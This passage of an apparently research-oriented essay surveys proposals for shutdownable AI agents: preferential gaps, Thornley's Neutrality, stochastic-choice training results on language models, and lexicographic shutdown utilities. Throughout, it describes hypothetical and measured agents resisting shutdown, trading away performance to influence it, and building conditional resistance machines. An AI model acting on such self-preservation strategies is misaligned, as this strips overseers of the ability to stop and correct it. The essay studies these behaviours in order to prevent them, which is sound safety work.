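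Leaving the gap open isn't enough. Robot's priors also disagree about Prevent, Leave and Cause, so it has no preference among them. If it chooses at random, it will often interfere. Thornley contrasts random choice with a view he attributes to Bewley and others, that an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo. He objects that there may be no obvious status quo. With a shutdown button, Leave is an obvious candidate if the agent can recognise it.

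A more serious problem is that these gaps come from ignorance. After the forecast narrows the probability of an open road to between 0.4 and 0.6, continuing is worth between 5.2 and 6.8. This is better than shutdown under every prior, so Robot prefers Prevent. We therefore expect agents that are better at predicting the world to have fewer of these gaps.

C-Completeness, one of the axioms for the objective preferences, requires the agent to rank every pair of constant acts, so there are no gaps in its preferences when it knows exactly what it would get. The fact-finding agent's trajectories are constant acts, so it still has a preference in at least 30 of its 36 pairs.

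### Disagreement about values

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which Bewley's rule represents with several priors, from indecisiveness in tastes. An agent indecisive in its tastes has a single prior but several utility functions. It can have a preferential gap between two options even when it knows exactly what each would lead to.

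As an example of how this could help, suppose the fact-finding agent has two utility functions. Both count the facts it discovers, but the first subtracts 10 if the trajectory is short and the second subtracts 10 if it is long.

| Trajectory | First function | Second function | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 5 facts | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Short, 3 facts | −7 | 3 | −7 |
| Long, 5 facts | 5 | −5 | −5 |
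| Long, 3 facts | 3 | −7 | −7 |

Suppose the agent prefers one trajectory to another only if both functions rank it higher. It then has no preference between the short trajectory with 5 facts and the long one with 3, since the first function ranks the long one higher and the second ranks the short one higher. The same is true of all 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. But when two trajectories have the same length, both functions rank the one with more facts higher, so the agent still has a reason to do its job.

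Taking the minimum breaks this arrangement. The lower score is always the number of facts minus 10, so the short trajectory with 5 facts scores −5, the long one with 3 facts scores −7, and the agent prefers the short one. The maximin agent therefore behaves as if it cared only about facts, and again has a preference in 30 of the 36 pairs. Taylor's agent has no gaps for the same reason, although it too has several utility functions.

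Even the agent that requires both functions to agree might give something up to influence its shutdown. Suppose it expects 3 facts whether its life is short or long, and can lower the chance of a short life from 50% to 10% by giving up one fact either way. This raises its expected utility from −2 to 1 under the first function but lowers it from −2 to −7 under the second. The functions disagree, so the agent has no preference and may well go ahead. It firmly refuses only if it would have to give up at least four facts.

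The gaps are also limited in size. If the agent could discover 20 facts in a long life, both functions would score that higher than a short life with 5. Designers could subtract more than 10, but the agent might then give up more to influence its shutdown. They need an agent that has no preference about when it shuts down and firmly refuses to give anything up to change it.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

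Thornley proposes to train agents that have many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Under POST, improving a trajectory by any amount does not make the agent prefer it to one of a different length. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

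An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would not be good enough. Thornley replies that a competent agent won't see itself as choosing between different lengths of life, because it will never be certain that an action rules out a particular length. If it gave a length zero probability, no later evidence could raise that probability. The agent will therefore give each possible length some probability whether it resists shutdown or allows it.

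Thornley's argument needs a further condition about such choices. For example, if a shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay a dollar to make some of them more likely. Thornley thinks competent agents will generally behave like this. He proves that an agent that satisfies this condition and a version of POST for lotteries also satisfies Neutrality, which means roughly that it won't give up anything to shift probability between different lengths of life.

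His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown uses up resources and so loses one paperclip, but makes a longer life much more likely.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

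An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it because doing so yields one more paperclip for each length of time the agent might run.

The agent with two utility functions could violate the ice-cream condition, since it has no preference against giving up one fact to make a long life more likely. It follows the usual independence condition, whereas Thornley shows that neutral agents must violate independence. So his proposal requires the agent to ignore how likely each length of life is, as well as to have conflicting values.

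Neutrality allows the agent to make long-term investments but does not require it to. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so Neutrality does not determine which the agent chooses. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for each length. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can adjust the scale of utility for each length to make the agent plan as if early shutdown were as likely as they choose.

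The derivation of Neutrality+ assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among lotteries of any one length, but Neutrality doesn't need this assumption. A cautious agent could take the minimum expected utility over its priors separately for each length. If resisting shutdown makes it worse off by one unit in every ambiguous state, each minimum falls by one, and the agent allows shutdown. Ambiguity about whether the button will be pressed wouldn't affect this comparison, provided that the agent could learn nothing about the other ambiguous states from the length of its life. But if the agent took a single minimum over all lengths together, it would assign every lottery a number and so have no preferential gaps.

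An agent with incomplete preferences might complete them because, as critics point out, a series of trades can otherwise leave it paying for something it could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but designers only need to know whether they can train an agent to do it.

### Where neutrality fails

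Neutrality stops an agent from resisting shutdown only if resistance makes it worse off for at least one length of life and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goals. One exception is accidental resistance, as when the paperclip agent builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several independent ways to shut the agent down would make this much less dangerous.

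A harder exception involves what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent can earn $3 late in its life, and people will probably shut it down early if the money is available. Before the toss, the agent could build a machine that resists shutdown only if the money is available. This raises its average total earnings from $2.50 to $3.33 if shutdown comes late, and leaves them at $2 if shutdown comes early. A neutral agent therefore builds the machine if building it is free. If building it uses up $1 of earnings, Neutrality+ favours not building it. Thornley expects that such schemes will usually use up enough resources to deter the agent, or that people will easily notice the version that uses the fewest. Both seem plausible, but neither is guaranteed.

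The agent can also be reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it will almost certainly remain in operation and earn another $100. If it steals, people will probably shut it down before it can earn the $100. On average, working earns $100 and stealing only $3. But stealing earns a dollar more than working whether shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals.

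His reply is that the thief won't resist, so people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good reply unless the agent does something irreversible before anybody stops it.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward designed to produce this behaviour. The agent repeats a task many times and cannot remember how long its earlier attempts lasted. Its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. The best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible for that length. In simple grid mazes, agents learned to do both.

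An advantage of this method over training an aversion to button manipulation is that trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasts.

Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural-network agents in larger sets of mazes and to four language models. They scored usefulness as the share of the best possible result an agent achieves for the length of life it has chosen. In unfamiliar mazes, the neutral agents scored about 0.74, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for agents with an ordinary reward. The language models scored at least 0.99 and also became much more random in choosing between short and long lives.

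The more important test let the models accept lower scores in order to influence their shutdown, a choice they had not seen in training. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of shutting down early with a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down later with one that scores 9. It can lower the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but both scores then fall by 2. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should still refuse. The table shows how often models did this after ordinary fine-tuning and after neutrality training, including on a second test where the possible gain was smaller.

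| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, neutral | Low-gain test, ordinary | Low-gain test, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

These results come from an October 2026 update. Cullen and colleagues reran their language-model experiments with the order of the options randomised, because they had found that the order partly explained some of their earlier results.

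The training clearly has an effect that randomness alone doesn't explain. More random answers would move the figures towards 50%, but Qwen3-14B fell below 50% on the low-gain test. The models also continued to influence shutdown at least 94% of the time when this improved their work for some length without harming it for any other. Still, on the main test all four models accepted a loss to influence their shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more. They had largely learned to choose at random between different lengths of life, but only partly learned to refuse such losses, as the theory says they should. This refusal depends on the ice-cream condition, and the models may not satisfy it reliably.

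### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad objects that this approach imposes a high "safety tax", meaning that it makes agents safer by making them perform worse. He imagines a maze in which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can gain three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only some of the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a thousand times as many. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares each result only with the best result for the same number of steps.

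He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case and replies that such reasoning fails only for people who prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference between a long life and a short one.

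This shows that the agent is consistent, but its user would still prefer to have the coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. Outside mazes with fixed outcomes, the loss would look more like the thief case, with the agent neglecting how its conduct affects whether people let it continue.

Thorstad is right that this loss could be arbitrarily large. In practice, users can reduce it by deciding for themselves how long the agent runs, and pressing the button if the extra steps are valuable. The loss from neutrality is largest when the agent knows much better than its users how long it should keep running. In those cases, users would also find it hardest to judge whether the agent was resisting shutdown for good reasons. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist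 shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence that it would is weak.

### Putting shutdown instructions first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends a different change. It starts with an agent that gets a bonus for following a person's instruction to shut down or carry on. The bonus has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. Suppose Robot could deliver 60 extra boxes a night by ignoring an instruction to shut down. A bonus worth 100 boxes is enough for one night, but two nights of disobedience would gain Robot 120. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which might be unknown in advance.

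An infinite bonus would be large enough but would make Robot useless. Infinity plus 40 boxes equals infinity plus 60, so Robot could not tell a poor plan from a good one. The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, under which Robot first compares how well its options comply with the shutdown instruction and considers boxes only if they comply equally well. No number of boxes can then outweigh an instruction, but Robot still prefers 60 boxes to 40.

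The paper warns against learning the first layer from people's choices. If the data doesn't record whether each person wanted the agent to stop, the agent will learn whatever most people wanted, and would then tend to either resist or seek shutdown. The paper suggests building in the first layer and learning only the second, but leaves open how to do this.

These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy Better Chances if each layer uses expected utility. So the First Theorem still matters before anyone has given an instruction. Suppose Robot will obey whatever the supervisor says, and will deliver 100 boxes if she lets it continue and 20 if she tells it to stop. The first layer is tied because Robot obeys either way, so it ranks the outcomes by boxes delivered and prefers to make an instruction to stop less likely. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's model because the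 person's wish is taken as given.

Designers could add interference with the button, or with the supervisor's decision, to the first layer, but they would first have to define interference, as with Taylor's agent.

Strict priority is also hard to combine with uncertainty. The paper notes that a literal rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch a coffee, because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. It considers a shutdown instruction easier to handle, because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But Robot could be unsure whether its off-switch will work. If testing the switch all night raised the chance of a successful shutdown by one in a trillion, strict priority would require Robot to do that and deliver nothing.
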